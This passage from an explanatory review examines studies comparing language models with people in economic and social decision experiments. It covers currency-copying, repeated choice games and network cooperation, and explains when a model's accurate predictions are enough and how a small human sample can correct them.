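The study compared the models' choices with a theory supported by earlier studies of people, but no people answered the same questions. If the theory is wrong about people, the models' failure to follow it is less of a problem. The prompts also did not ask the models to play a person. A model could read a line such as "I need a chef's knife" as a customer's request, so it may have chosen what it thought the customer wanted, a possibility that Sun and colleagues also raise.

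### Copying a choice without its reason

A model can also reach a human-like answer by copying a report of what people chose. In *Mimicry without understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one experiment, they told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which shows a liking for Tenits. In another, they told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which is what anyone who valued the currencies equally would choose.

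The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. They took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency people had chosen, and this effect was about equally strong in both experiments. GPT-4o's explanations always described people's choice of 12 units of one currency over 11 of the other as a preference for the currency. The models had apparently copied which currency people chose and ignored the amounts.

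Copying became less common when it cost more, but it did not stop. When people had shown a real preference and the sure amount was 10, 37.5 percent of runs followed that preference. When the sure amount was 5, half of what the lottery paid, 17 percent did.

The models also copied the size of biases reported in human studies. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.09 times as heavily as equal gains without any research in its prompt, and 1.79 times as heavily with an abstract reporting a ratio of 1.96 in people. The prompt included an instruction to use only the information provided, which may explain some of the increase. Published findings in a prompt can therefore set the size of a simulated bias without reproducing whatever causes it in people.

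These experiments used two old models and had no human sample. The benchmark for the currency choices was logic, and people might fail it too. Before the list of choices, the prompt included the phrase "people tend to treat them differently", which could lead a human reader to infer a preference as well.

### Similar totals from the last outcome

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, compared people with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models that are now obsolete. Each of the 110 people played one of the four games given to the models, choosing between options A and B 100 times. Neither the people nor the models were told the odds, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid.

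- Rare loss: A always pays 0. B pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise.
- Rare win: A always pays 0. B loses 1 with probability 0.9 and pays 10 otherwise.
- Paid together: half the time A pays 6 and B pays 8, and otherwise both pay 0.
- Paid in turn: at random, either A pays 6 and B pays 0, or B pays 9 and A pays 0.

The table compares the players' choices with those of a rule that always picks whichever option paid more in the previous round. The ranges cover both models, each tested with two ways of showing the earlier rounds.

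| Game | People chose B | Models chose B | People agreed with the rule | Models agreed with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss | 71% | 74–90% | 67% | 81–98% |
| Rare win | 28% | 14–49% | 69% | 56–96% |
| Paid together | 91% | 59–96% | 73% | 63–76% |
| Paid in turn | 65% | 50–61% | 58% | 87–100% |

In the rare-loss and rare-win games, both people and models mostly preferred the option with the lower expected value, as if they underweighted the rare outcome. A researcher who looked only at these totals could conclude that the models had reproduced a well-known human bias.

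The game in which the options paid in turn separates the processes best. The better option changes at random, so always choosing B would match the simple rule only about half the time. People's choices matched the rule 58 percent of the time, while both models' choices matched it 100 percent of the time when the earlier rounds appeared as a chat. The rare-loss game is less informative because always choosing B would match the rule about 90 percent of the time. In the rare-win game, GPT-4o mini sometimes followed another rule that also uses only the last round, repeating a choice after a gain and switching otherwise.

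People and the models also reacted differently to rare outcomes. After B's rare loss of 10, people who had just chosen A were more likely to switch to B than after an ordinary gain (58 percent compared with 48). The rare outcome's influence on people's choices was weakest three rounds later and then grew again. Horowitz and Plonsky think this happens because people look for patterns in the sequence. The models reacted strongly in the next round, but the effect was almost gone by the round after that.

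Giving models only the information people had was therefore not enough to make them learn as people do. The study did not test whether telling them to play as a human would help.

A larger experiment found a similar difference in groups. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier human experiment using LLM agents, with the same rules and player networks, so its results could also be compared directly with human ones. In each round, players chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them. For each pair of neighbours, both earned 7 if they cooperated and nothing if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing.

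Of nine open-weight models, Llama 4 came closest to the human level of cooperation, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, much as people's had, but this is weak evidence of similarity because the model had been selected for its match to the human totals. On a grid network, people cooperated in an average of 36.8 percent of rounds, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The simulated players averaged 29.1 percent, with a standard deviation of only 6.9 points. The simulated players also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done.

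The three personas the researchers tried gave similar results, and none solved the problem. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with ones that chose at random made the rises and falls in cooperation on the fixed networks more like those among people, but it did not correct how the other players responded to their neighbours.

### When the right choices are enough

A forecaster can reasonably argue that the process does not matter if they have measured the model's accuracy on the kind of case where they will use it. A shop that wants to know how many customers will buy the fancy jam does not need to know why they buy it, and a model could predict the number well for the wrong reasons.

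Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that such a measurement is reliable when the researcher defines a complete set of tasks, draws some at random, collects human answers to them, and keeps part of those answers for testing. The measured accuracy then applies to the whole set, within a margin of error, even if the model has memorised some of the tasks. Manning and Horton used this method with their 883,320 games.

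If the test tasks are not a random sample from a defined set, the model's training data must not include them or similar tasks. Otherwise, the model's accuracy on published experiments may overstate its accuracy on new ones. Such overlap is hard to rule out for the largest models because their developers usually do not publish the training data.

Process matters more when the forecast goes beyond the tested cases. A model that has predicted jam sales at ordinary prices may fail when the price doubles, as in the example of the fixed bonus for fancy jam. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) similarly says that in simulations of groups, believable behaviour may be enough for brainstorming or for showing that something could happen, but exploring an unknown scenario requires a plausible account of what produces the behaviour. *XChoice* (2026) offers one way to check,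 which is to fit the same decision model to human and simulated choices and compare the weights. This can reveal, for example, that a language model gives price too little weight, even when most of its choices match people's.

Accurate predictions can also lead to a wrong estimate of an effect. Suppose two parties have the same number of supporters, and the average donation would be $20 in one party and $22 in the other. A model that predicts $21 for everyone gets the overall average right and is $1 off for each party, but it misses the difference between them. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which predictions were 90 percent accurate but still biased an estimate by roughly 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

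Matching the direction of most human effects can be weak evidence that a model resembles people, because a model that finds an effect almost everywhere will reproduce many real ones. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of 156 experiments in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant among people.

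A researcher can correct some of these errors with a smaller human sample. Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of 10,000 people will buy a product. The researcher asks 500 of them, chosen at random, and 45 percent say they will, although the model had predicted 58 percent for those 500. Subtracting the 13-point error from the overall prediction gives 47 percent. This correction can work even if the model doesn't decide as people do, but it requires human answers from the same population to the same question. It improves on the human sample alone only if the model's predictions carry enough information about people's answers.
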